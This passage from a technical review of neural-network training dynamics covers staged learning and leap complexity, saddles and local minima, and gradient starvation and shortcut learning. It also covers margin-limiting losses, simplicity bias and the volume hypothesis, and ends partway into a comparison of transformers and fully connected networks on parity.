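z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄  and  z₁z₂z₃z₄

Both functions depend on the same four inputs, and training has to identify which four. The longer function is much easier to learn. Its first term depends on z₁ alone, so the gradient has a clear signal for that input from the start. Once the network uses z₁, the second term makes z₂ easy to find, and so on. In the shorter function, none of the four inputs predicts the answer without the other three, and the initial gradient contains only a weak signal for them, on the order of d^(−3/2).

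Abbe and colleagues measure this with leap complexity. A function's leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one term brings in when the terms are added one at a time, in the most favourable order. It is 1 for the longer function and 4 for the shorter. They conjecture that, ignoring logarithmic factors, SGD with a fresh example at every step needs on the order of d steps for a leap of 1 or 2, and d^(k−1) steps for a larger leap k, where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the longer function would take roughly 100 steps to learn and the shorter roughly a million.

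In one simulation with 100 inputs, a network of 300 hidden units was trained on a sum of four products, z₁, z₁···z₅, z₁···z₉ and z₁···z₁₄. The loss fell in stages as the network found one input, then four more, four more and finally five more, with long plateaus in between. A version of the conjecture has been proved for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and a modified form of SGD, for a restricted class of functions. The proof of staged learning covers only cases where the leaps get larger as training goes on.

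Learning easy things first can therefore help with a hard task, because the early terms help the network find the later ones. A spurious feature usually doesn't help in this way. If the target is z₅ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, the network can find z₅ quickly, but the leap is still 4, because knowing z₅ doesn't help it find the other inputs.

### When the stages blur or vanish

Large random starting weights put a network far from the paths on which it would act like a narrower one. As Zhang and colleagues increased the initialisation scale in simulations, the plateaus became shorter. At intermediate scales the plateaus were less visible, but the network still learned roughly from simple to complex. Learning in stages depends on starting near one of these paths, and small weights are only one way to do that. Linear networks that started with large weights of low rank also learned in stages, but their loss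 dropped immediately, without the initial plateau.

If all the components of the data are equally strong, a linear network learns them together after the first plateau. In linear self-attention, equal strengths shorten the plateaus but don't remove them, because the heads still start at different sizes. Adding heads also shortens the plateaus, since the largest starting values then lie closer together. Extra width makes little difference to the timing in linear networks.

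There is no reason to expect some architectures to learn in several stages. An ordinary linear network with a single output can represent any of its possible functions with one effective unit, so it doesn't need a second. In a network with tanh units, the units behave almost linearly while their weights are small, and their weights become proportional to each other, as in a linear network. But the weights don't stay proportional, so nothing guides the network to a second saddle.

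A network can also learn more than one feature in a single stage. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) studies deep networks with smooth units and a single output, where the target is a sum of several nonlinear features. During the first saddle escape, the features grow together, in proportions that the target and the inputs determine in advance.

Rawal and DeWeese also calculate how long the first plateau lasts if the first r layers start with weights of size ε and the other layers start at ordinary size. The length doesn't depend on ε for r = 1, grows like log(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows like 1/ε^(r−2) for larger r. With ε = 0.01, these factors are about 4.6, 100 and 10,000 for two, three and four small layers, so a few poorly scaled layers could make the plateau last for an entire training run. The optimiser Muon, discussed in a later section,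 can avoid some of these saddles.

### Whether training gets stuck

Training slows near saddles, but it can get stuck permanently at a local minimum. In the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied, every local minimum is global, though this doesn't guarantee that training is fast. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, which extend linear networks by letting units multiply their inputs together. It proves that if such a network can represent the target, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights for its function is global.

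Yet gradient descent cannot learn parity in any reasonable number of steps, even though these networks can represent it. Parity is whether some unknown subset of the inputs contains an odd number of 1s. Furman and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a very flat saddle around the half-learned solution. For n inputs, the loss near the saddle falls no faster than about the (n/2)th power of the distance moved. With 40 inputs, moving by 0.1 would lower the loss by something like 10^(−20) at most.

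The tendency to learn simple solutions can leave ReLU networks permanently stuck. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, analyse networks with one hidden layer and small starting weights. At first the output is almost zero, so each error nearly equals the right answer and barely changes. The hidden units turn quickly while they are still small, and most of them end up pointing in a few directions set by the data before they grow. This early alignment keeps the number of effective units low.

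Boursier and Flammarion prove that training can fail to fit even three examples. One data set that meets their conditions has the inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 and the targets 1.1, 0.1 and 1.1. Two ReLU units can fit this V shape exactly. But during training, all the units that could help fit the data end up with weights pointing in the same direction, and each then responds equally to all three inputs. Together they act as one linear unit, and training ends at the best straight line through the points, which is flat at about 0.77.

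To improve on this, the network would need a unit that responds to only one side of the V, and none is left. Adding units doesn't help, even infinitely many, because they all turn the same way. The result requires each unit's outgoing weight to start at least as large as its incoming weights taken together. Otherwise, some outgoing weights change sign early on, and the network learns this data set perfectly. Larger starting weights also make it easier to reach zero loss, but they can give worse results on new data, so Boursier and Flammarion suggest an intermediate scale as a compromise. They also suspect that solutions of this kind may generalise well despite fitting the training data badly.

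With ordinary starting weights, extra units usually help. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, used one ReLU network with 17 hidden units to generate the right answers and trained a second network to match it. They averaged the loss over all possible inputs, so a shortage of data couldn't cause failures. The poor local minima fall into families by how many of the second network's units point opposite to the unit they should match. The remaining units adjust to offset the error from the reversed ones, which brings the gradient to zero and holds the reversed units in place. The table shows where 10,000 runs ended for each width.

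| Hidden units in the second network | Global minimum | One reversed | Two reversed | Three reversed | Four reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 13.09% | 27.52% | 29.05% | 18.94% | 7.55% |
| 18 | 59.29% | 0% | 2.10% | 10.83% | 8.99% |
| 19 | 99.63% | 0% | 0.05% | 0.31% | 0% |

An extra unit gives training a new direction to move in. A point that was a minimum in the narrower network can become a saddle in the wider one, as the best three-unit solution did when a fourth unit was added. One extra unit does not remove every minimum where training can get stuck, and some of those that remain have no counterpart in the narrower network. The size of the benefit also varies. In another comparison in the same paper, 77.5% of plain gradient descent runs with 19 units reached the global minimum, compared with 99.48% when training also adjusted the output weights.

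At some apparent minima, the loss is still falling, but extremely slowly. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found long channels in which two hidden units become more and more alike while their outgoing weights grow without limit, one positive and one negative. The two units' contributions largely cancel, leaving a small difference that the network uses. For example, outgoing weights of 500 and −500 on two units whose input sums differ by 0.002·x produce roughly x times the slope of the unit's nonlinear function, which a single ordinary unit cannot compute.

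Small networks often reached such channels when trained on a range of regression tasks, especially when the target function was rough. Their final losses were similar to those at ordinary local minima. Martinelli and colleagues also found that 10% to 30% of runs in very small networks with one output and no biases stopped at a flat stretch where two units were exact duplicates, which left the network stuck at a smaller network's solution. Adding biases removed almost all of these stretches.

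Traps like these keep the training loss high, so they can't explain shortcuts that fit the training data, such as the location rule. Extra width makes it easier to reach a low loss, but it doesn't favour the intended solution over such a shortcut. Learning in stages can even favour the shortcut. If the network first learns a simple shortcut that brings the loss to zero, the gradient vanishes and learning stops before the later stage in which the network would have learned the intended rule.

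## How an easy feature keeps the intended one from being learned

The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), is the usual loss for classifiers and never reaches zero, so a shortcut slows the learning of other features without quite stopping it. How much it slows that learning depends largely on the training examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

### The pull of an example

The slope of the logistic loss gives an example with margin m a pull on the parameters of

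1/(1 + e^m)

At the start of training, m is about 0, so the pull is 0.5. Once a shortcut has raised m to 4, the pull falls to 0.018. The pull multiplies the example's gradient for every parameter, including the ones that would detect the intended feature.

Suppose the shortcut gives majority examples a margin of 4 and minority examples, on which it points to the wrong label, a margin of −4. If 5% of the training examples are in the minority, each of them has a pull of 0.982, and together they contribute 0.05 × 0.982 = 0.049 to the average. The majority contributes 0.95 × 0.018 = 0.017, so the minority has more influence on the next step. With no minority examples, the average pull is 0.018, and almost nothing pushes the network to learn the intended feature.

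*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a case where some features are more common than others. The network learns a common feature first, which leaves little gradient for a rare one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength in *Gradient Starvation*.

The earlier classification example, with the features (2, 1) for one class and (−2, −1) for the other, shows how the size of the large feature affects learning of the small one. When a linear model starts from zero and trains for 100 units of time (steps multiplied by step size), the weight on the small feature reaches 1.24. It would reach 4.57 if the large feature were absent, and only 0.44 if the large feature were twice as large. The small feature is equally informative in all three cases.

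Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two weakly coupled features in a very wide network trained with weight decay. They also trained a ReLU network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line separated the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, and the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

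In one thought experiment, a chess book has a red arrow marking the best move in every position. A network can get zero loss by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows, and once it follows the arrows, training doesn't push it to learn anything else. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that gradient starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature also works on new data, starvation may keep the network from fitting weaker patterns that are only noise.

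### A proof for a small network

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows the competition between an easy feature and the intended one through a whole training run. Each input has d entries, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two entries, +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. The third entry is the spurious feature. It equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples, the minority group. All other entries are noise.

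The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Four units are enough to compute XOR exactly, but neither of the first two entries predicts the label without the other. In the terms of the previous section, XOR has a leap of 2 and the spurious feature a leap of 1. SGD trains both layers on the logistic loss, with fresh examples at every step, and the run goes through three phases:

1. **Alignment.** Very quickly, each unit's weight on the spurious feature takes the same sign as the unit's outgoing weight. From then on, every unit pushes the output towards the spurious feature.
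2. **Exponential growth.** The weights on the spurious feature grow like compound interest. The weights for XOR can grow at a similar rate, but the constant push that gets them going is weaker by a factor of about √d, which is 100 for 10,000 inputs. By the end of this phase the network predicts the spurious feature on almost every input.
3. **Suppression.** This phase takes up most of the run. Majority examples have margins of about +γ and minority examples about −γ, where γ is the average squared weight on the spurious feature. As γ grows, the majority's pull shrinks roughly like e^(−γ). The spurious feature's growth slows down, and XOR barely grows at all.

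LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d increases, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group. This holds after about as many training steps as the network would need to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent.

The proof requires the minority share λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs d grows. The pulls from the two groups explain why. The spurious feature stops growing when the majority's pull towards it equals the minority's pull away from it, at γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ). With a 5% minority this is 2.94, so training would have reduced the margin of 4 in the calculation above. At this balance, both groups still pull towards XOR, because it is right for both, and their combined pull is 2λ(1 − λ).

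LaBonte and Muthukumar use this to estimate roughly when the XOR weight overtakes the spurious one in a single unit that starts at the balance with a small XOR weight w₀. The estimated time is ln(√γ/w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), and the table gives its values for w₀ = 0.001.

| Minority share λ | Margin at the balance | Combined pull towards XOR | Time until XOR overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.18 | 18 |
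| 5% | 2.94 | 0.095 | 27 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.020 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.002 | 571 |

Simulations with 100 inputs are broadly consistent with this account. When the minority share was large enough, the weights on the spurious feature rose and then fell, and several units learned XOR around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups perfectly but retained the shortcut, with some units specialised in XOR and others in the spurious feature.

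This evidence is preliminary, since nobody has proved that a full network learns XOR when the minority share stays constant. The theorem also covers only one intended and one spurious feature, in a network with a single hidden layer.

### Fitting the exceptions with noise

Every training step in that model uses new examples, so the network can't memorise the minority examples. With a fixed training set it can, and their strong influence on training may then lead it to learn something other than the intended feature.

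Puli and colleagues show this with a linear model in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each input has an intended feature (+1 or −1) that always equals the label, a shortcut (+10 or −10), and 298 noise entries. The shortcut has the correct sign in 90% of the 1,000 training examples but only 10% of the test examples. The trained model classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples. Its test accuracy was about 90% when the shortcut had the correct sign and about 30% when it didn't.

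The training loss had fallen to around one billionth, even on the minority, so the model had fitted the exceptions, mainly by using their noise. One way to do this is to multiply each minority example's noise entries by its label, add up the results, and use a small multiple of the sum as the weights on the noise entries. With about 100 minority examples, each one's margin rises by about 298 times that multiple, while a majority example's margin changes by a random amount, typically about 173 times the multiple in either direction. The rise grows in proportion to the number of noise entries and the random change only with its square root, so with more noise entries the model can fit the minority with less damage to the majority.

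The shortcut itself is cheap because it is large. A weight of 0.1 on it gives a margin of 1, for which the intended feature needs a weight of 1. This matters because gradient descent approaches the widest-margin separator, the one that needs the smallest weights. Puli and colleagues prove that this separator relies more on the shortcut than on the intended feature, with high probability, if three conditions hold:

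- the minority is less than a tenth of a sufficiently large training set
- there are enough noise entries relative to the size of the minority
- the shortcut is large enough.

New minority examples have different noise, so the model does no better than chance on them.

This problem differs from a lack of gradient, because the minority examples produced enough gradient to bring their own loss almost to zero. The model fitted them by memorising them, which was easier than learning the intended rule. A 5% minority can therefore be enough for the intended rule to be learned in the XOR model, but not in a data set small enough to memorise.

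### Losses that limit the margin

A model that relies on the shortcut tends to give majority examples larger margins than minority ones. Puli and colleagues therefore propose losses that are lowest when every example has the same moderate margin. They prove that in their linear task, with more examples than input dimensions, a model can give all the training examples an equal margin only if it uses the intended feature alone. It can't equalise the margins by fitting noise, because there are more margins than weights.

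One of their losses follows the logistic loss up to a chosen margin u, then rises as its mirror image. Another adds a penalty proportional to the square of the network's output. Pezeshki and colleagues had already proposed this penalty, under the name spectral decoupling, because in their theory it stops the learning of one feature from interfering with the learning of another.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as below 5 or not, and the digit's colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a perfect rule based on shape would score 75%. On the test images, the network scored 23.7% after ordinary training and 68.4% after training with the penalty. The penalised network had still learned the colour rule, because both networks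 scored 9.4% on images with colour but no digit. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so shape could outweigh colour when a digit was present. The researchers used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty, which engineers who didn't know about the shortcut could not have done.

How much the penalty helps on photographs is less clear. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious feature, and blond men make up less than 1% of the training images. Researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the network does worst. Pezeshki and colleagues found that the penalty raised it from 40.4% to 83.2%, while Puli and colleagues found that the same kind of penalty raised it from 72.8% to 81.4%.

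The penalised networks did about equally well, but the ordinary ones differed by more than 30 points. Puli and colleagues had tuned the step size and weight decay of ordinary training, which could change its worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. Much of the larger gain may therefore reflect a weak baseline. They suggest that large step sizes and strong weight decay also keep margins from growing. Across CelebA, a set of bird photographs and a set of online comments, their four losses beat tuned ordinary training by about 5 to 10 points. These are averages of only two runs each.

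Limiting the margin doesn't remove every reason for relying on a shortcut. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon prove that when the penalty on a linear network's output becomes very strong, the decision boundary approaches the one squared error would give. That boundary can also favour the shortcut.

Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. In very wide networks, the kernel hardly changes during training. The kernel then splits the data into patterns called eigenfunctions, and the network learns each one at a rate given by a number called its eigenvalue. For a linear network, the kernel is essentially the inner product of the two inputs.

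Consider four clusters of examples whose centres have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. Two clusters have the shortcut and contain 45% of the examples each. The other two contain 5% each. If the variance within clusters is 0.05 in every direction, the formulas that Lim and colleagues derive give the following:

| | Large cluster (45%) | Small cluster (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue: share + variance | 0.50 | 0.10 |
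| Final weight: share / (share + variance) | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The network learns the large clusters' directions five times as fast as the small clusters' directions, and still gives them nearly twice the weight after training. If the variance within clusters were 0.0005, the final weights would be nearly equal, at 0.999 and 0.990, so the lasting imbalance depends on that variance. A feature that is learned faster doesn't always end up with more influence. In the same formulas, moving a cluster's centre further from the origin raises its eigenvalue but can lower its final weight.

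### Predictive features and available features

So far the easy feature has been larger, simpler or more common than the intended one, but it can also be less accurate. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They measured a feature's simplicity by the minimum number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use that feature as well as possible. A simple feature needs only one threshold to separate the classes, while along a complex feature the classes alternate in five or seven slabs, so the boundary needs four or six pieces.

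In one experiment, Shah and colleagues gave each example one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling all the complex features between examples made no difference to how well the trained network separated the classes, but shuffling the simple one reduced it to chance. In another experiment, they stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or a truck, so that the digit and the vehicle both gave the label. Four standard image networks ignored the vehicle, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

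They then made the simple feature only 95% predictive and kept the seven-slab features perfectly predictive. Without the simple feature, the networks learned the complex ones and scored 100% on new data. With it, they scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data but only about 94% to 95% on new data. They must have fitted most of the exceptions in a way that did not generalize, much as the linear model did with noise.

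Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs made the networks use the complex features. The data sets were artificial, with each feature in its own coordinate or block of the input. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that this early work had no general definition of a feature and give a rigorous one for networks with one hidden layer.

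Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it gives the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). Such experiments often mix the two. They generated data from two correlated features, an intended one with 90% predictivity and a shortcut with between 50% and 90%. They multiplied each feature by a chosen factor, placed it along a random direction in a 100-dimensional input, and trained networks on 3,200 examples.

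When two features are correlated and neither predicts the label perfectly, even an ideal classifier may use both. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the best possible classifier for the same data would. Networks preferred the larger feature when both were equally predictive, and they could prefer a large enough shortcut even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the intended feature and 85% predictive, deeper networks were more biased toward it.

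Linear models showed little bias in these experiments, unlike in those of Puli and colleagues, because the data differ. Here the classes overlap and the inputs vary along only two directions, so the logistic loss has a single minimum. Making a feature larger only makes its weight proportionally smaller. Puli and colleagues used separable classes and hundreds of noise entries, which allow many solutions that fit the training data perfectly.

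Hermann and colleagues also offer a proof that very wide linear networks have no availability bias and ReLU networks do. The proof assumes that examples within a class barely vary, and it replaces the ReLU kernel with an approximation. Lim and colleagues criticise the first assumption because real examples vary widely, and in their analysis this variation gives linear networks a lasting bias.

In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network on pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours were the two features. The network relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when it was less predictive. They then trained the same kind of network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the bird was 99% predictive of the label. The network relied on the background more than was justified by how well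 it predicted the label. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, improved accuracy on pictures where the bird and the background indicated different labels.

Lim and colleagues suggest measuring availability in real data by how closely a set of labels matches the top eigenfunctions of the network's kernel. On the bird and celebrity photographs, labels based on a shortcut were more available than the true ones. However, the researchers chose the shortcut labels using the network's predictions on test images, so they had already selected labels that were easy for the network to learn.

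### When more data changes the choice

If a shortcut is less predictive than the intended rule, each additional training example adds to the cost of using it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use this to predict when a network will switch. Imagine sending the labels of N examples to someone who already has the inputs. You first describe a decision rule, then send whatever information the rule leaves out. Apart from randomness that no rule could predict, the length of the message is

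bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per example

Marty and colleagues propose that networks behave roughly as if they chose the rule with the shortest message. The table uses invented numbers to show how the choice could change.

| Rule | Bits to describe it | Extra bits per example | Shortest message when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.30 | below 3,600 |
| Intended rule | 1,000 | 0.05 | 3,600 to 180,000 |
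| Complex but unreliable cues | 10,000 | 0 | above 180,000 |

As the training set grows, the intended rule first replaces the shortcut, because what it saves on each example eventually adds up to more than the extra length of its description. With far more data, it can also become worthwhile to learn complicated cues that reveal where an example came from, such as details specific to one hospital's scans. These cues improve predictions on data from the same sources but may fail elsewhere, in which case a smaller training set could give a more reliable network.

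To test this, Marty and colleagues again used coloured digits, adding a watermark in the rightmost column of pixels. Each data source had its own set of random watermark patterns, which the network could use only by memorising them. To estimate a rule's description length, they trained networks on data in which only the relevant feature was informative, and added up the extra loss on new examples until the network had learned the rule. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

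The predictions were accurate. When colour predicted the label less reliably, networks switched to shape with fewer examples, and when there were more watermark patterns, they needed more examples before they stopped relying on shape. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks switched gradually, though. The theory predicts a sudden switch because it covers only rules that use one type of feature.

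The account explains little about why a network finds one feature harder than another, because it measures the length of each rule by training networks on it. But it does explain which shortcuts a network will still learn from a larger data set. A shortcut that is always right on the training data needs no extra bits per example, so adding more examples that fit it can never make a longer rule take fewer bits in total. Adding a million more games with red arrows to the chess book would not lead the network to learn chess, but adding enough games without arrows would.

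## How much the architecture decides before training starts

The design of the convolutional network in the stars and moons example ruled out the location shortcut before training began. Most architectures can represent both the shortcut and the intended rule, but far more of their parameter settings may compute one than the other. According to the volume hypothesis, this imbalance affects which function the network learns more than gradient descent does, so almost any method of fitting the training data would tend to find the same kind of function.

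### Guessing until a network fits

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni et al., 2023) tested this by training networks without gradients. Its simplest method, guess-and-check, redraws all the parameters at random until the network classifies every training example correctly.

Let V(f), the volume of a function f, be the chance that a randomly drawn setting computes it. If f fits the training data, the chance that guess-and-check ends with f is

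V(f) / (total volume of all the functions that fit)

Suppose 1% of settings compute the location rule, 0.001% compute the shape rule, and no other function fits the training data. Guess-and-check then finds the location rule about 999 times in 1,000. It doesn't use the slope of the loss, so if gradient descent does better on the same architecture and data, the improvement must come from gradient descent.

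Guess-and-check is extremely slow. Labels chosen by coin toss would match 32 two-class examples about once in 4.3 billion tries. In slides about the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues describe using between 2 and 32 training images and LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters. LeNet can fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, yet the networks that guess-and-check found were about as accurate on test images as those trained with SGD.

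*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) argues that this comparison put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once SGD has classified the training images correctly. The gradient is then almost zero, and SGD stops with its decision boundary still close to some of the images.

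Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess-and-check on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With a standard initialisation scale, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guess-and-check's accuracy stayed the same, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't affect which class these networks choose.

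Their other objection is to how Chiang and colleagues grouped the networks, rescaling each network's weights and then comparing networks with similar losses. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that SGD would do much better without this grouping, since most of the networks found by guessing have higher losses. Grouping by loss therefore hides one of SGD's contributions, a wider margin.

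Peleg and Hein also object that the rescaling makes networks of different widths hard to compare. Chiang and colleagues found that, at a given loss, guess-and-check improved as networks got wider. Peleg and Hein found the opposite when they rescaled each network by how steeply its output changes with its input. They also ran SGD starting from guesses that already fitted all the training images, and SGD made almost all of them more accurate on test images.

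So gradient descent clearly contributes something. But guess-and-check reached 82.8% with only 16 examples, far above the 50% expected from chance. Most weight settings of this network that fit the data generalize fairly well, and SGD finds ones that generalize unusually well.

### Larger training sets

To study larger training sets, researchers have borrowed methods from physics that estimate volumes in weight space without waiting for a random guess to fit the data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used one of these methods on four tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. Among weight settings with low training loss, the most common kind did at least as well on new data as networks trained with SGD. The advantage was larger in narrower networks.

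Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that these results differed from those of Peleg and Hein because of the amount of training data. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, so they could measure a volume by counting networks. Their algorithm flips a few weights at a time and continually estimates how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It is more likely to accept a move to a rare combination than to a common one. Once it visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates show how common each one is.

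The table gives test accuracy for a network with about 76,000 weights, trained on handwritten digits from ten classes. The second column gives the most common accuracy among all the networks that fit the training images.

| Training images | Typical network that fits | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

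Across three architectures and two data sets, the gap generally narrowed as the training set grew, but it never closed. The smallest gap with 600 images was 5.4 points.

The gap may have narrowed partly because both scores were approaching 100%. In the table, the typical network makes 1.7 times as many errors as one trained by gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On pictures of clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So the evidence that gradient descent matters less with more data is mixed, and 600 images is still a small training set.

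### Width, depth and low rank

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved their results for matrix factorisation. The earlier 2 × 2 example, in which three entries are 1 and the bottom-right entry is unknown, shows why width matters. If the matrix has rank one, the missing entry must also be 1.

Guess-and-check draws random entries for a 2 × k matrix and a k × 2 matrix, where k is the width, and multiplies the two to get a guess at the full matrix. With k = 1, every product has rank one, so any guess that matches the three known entries also has a 1 in the fourth position.

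When k is very large, each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms. If we rescale the sums to keep their typical size constant, the four entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero. Three of them give no information about the fourth, so a guess that fits the three known entries is no more accurate on the missing one than a guess that doesn't.

Alexander and colleagues prove that the performance of guess-and-check falls to chance in this way as width increases. Gradient descent avoids the problem because it is biased towards low rank, as described earlier.

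Guess-and-check also provably improves with depth. When we multiply many random matrices of a fixed size, the product stretches some directions much more than others, and the difference grows with every layer, so a deep product is usually close to rank one after rescaling. If the true matrix also has rank one, most deep guesses that match the three known entries have a fourth entry near 1.

These arguments assume that the true matrix has low rank, so a bias towards low rank helps. The formal guarantee for gradient descent covers only two layers with no nonlinear function between them. For other cases, the evidence that gradient descent generalises well comes from experiments.

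Image networks behave differently. Peleg and Hein found that extra width helped SGD and left guess-and-check roughly unchanged. Extra layers made guess-and-check worse and didn't help SGD, at least with 32 or fewer training examples. Pakman and colleagues found that typical solutions improved with width, while depth had mixed effects. Depth may make low-rank functions more common without doing the same for good digit classifiers, so the theorems don't give a general rule for choosing an architecture.

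### What random networks compute

The volume hypothesis doesn't explain why functions that generalise well should have large volumes. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) propose that these functions have large volumes because they are simple.

The main experiment used a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and an output of 0 or 1. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. When its parameters were set at random, some functions appeared again and again. If all the functions were equally likely, even 10 billion random settings would almost certainly never produce the same one twice.

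When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by how often they appeared, the probability of the function at rank r was close to 1/(88.7 × r). According to this formula, about 1.1% of all settings produce the most common function, and the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is an extrapolation, because a sample of 10 billion settings can reveal only the most common functions.

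The common functions were simple in the sense that their outputs, written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, contained few distinct patterns and so were easy to compress. Valle Pérez and colleagues connect this to a bound from information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that the network computes f when its parameters are set at random, K(f) estimates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants for the network. The upper bound on P(f) falls exponentially as K(f) grows, but a simple function can still be rare because its probability may be far below the bound. The bound also doesn't show that simple functions are the right ones, and the trained network generalised poorly when the target function was complex.

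Valle Pérez and colleagues apply their findings about random networks to trained ones by assuming that SGD is about equally likely to pick any of the settings that fit the data. Pakman and colleagues describe later work in which Mingard and colleagues argued that SGD behaves roughly this way under strong assumptions such as infinite width. The guess-and-check results show that the assumption of near-uniform choice can fail badly in finite networks with few training examples.

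### Changing the activation function

The preference for simple functions also depends on the network's architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024) traces it to components such as the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function each unit applies. On a single input x, a ReLU unit bends once, however large its weight, while a unit that computes sin(10x) crosses zero 31 times between −5 and 5. With random weights, networks of such sine units tend to compute much more irregular functions than ReLU networks do.

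*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a different activation function could change which shortcut a network takes. Like Shah and colleagues, they joined handwritten digits to small photographs so that either part gave the label. A fully connected network with ReLU units relied on the digit and scored no better than chance (10% for ten classes) on test images where only the photograph was informative.

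They then used a computer to design new activation functions. Each was a curve made of straight segments between about 50 points. An inner loop trained a freshly initialised network with the current curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve the network's score on validation images, which the inner loop had not used. They did this with two sets of validation images, one where only the digit was informative and one where only the photograph was, and got a curve tuned for each.

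Networks with the first activation function relied more on the digit, and networks with the second relied more on the photograph. Only the activation function differed, and the training images were equally ambiguous in both cases. However, networks with the second function were less accurate on photographs than a network trained on data where only the photographs gave the label. With enough training, the networks went back to relying mainly on the simpler feature, so the effect depended on stopping early.

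The method can't find the intended feature without validation images that show which part the designers care about. Making networks favour complex functions in general wouldn't solve the problem either. Teney and colleagues found that ReLU was already close to the best choice for classifying ordinary images, but that networks did better on many tables of mixed data with activation functions that produced sharper changes. On addition modulo 27, a learned activation function made training about ten times faster.

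### Transformers, fully connected networks and parity

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compares fully connected networks with transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The task is the parity problem from earlier, where the inputs are strings of bits and an unknown half of the bits determines the label.

With 8,000 training examples, both architectures learned parity on 16-bit strings and classified new strings perfectly, although they had seen at most about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. A lookup table could also have fitted the training examples, but neither architecture learned one.

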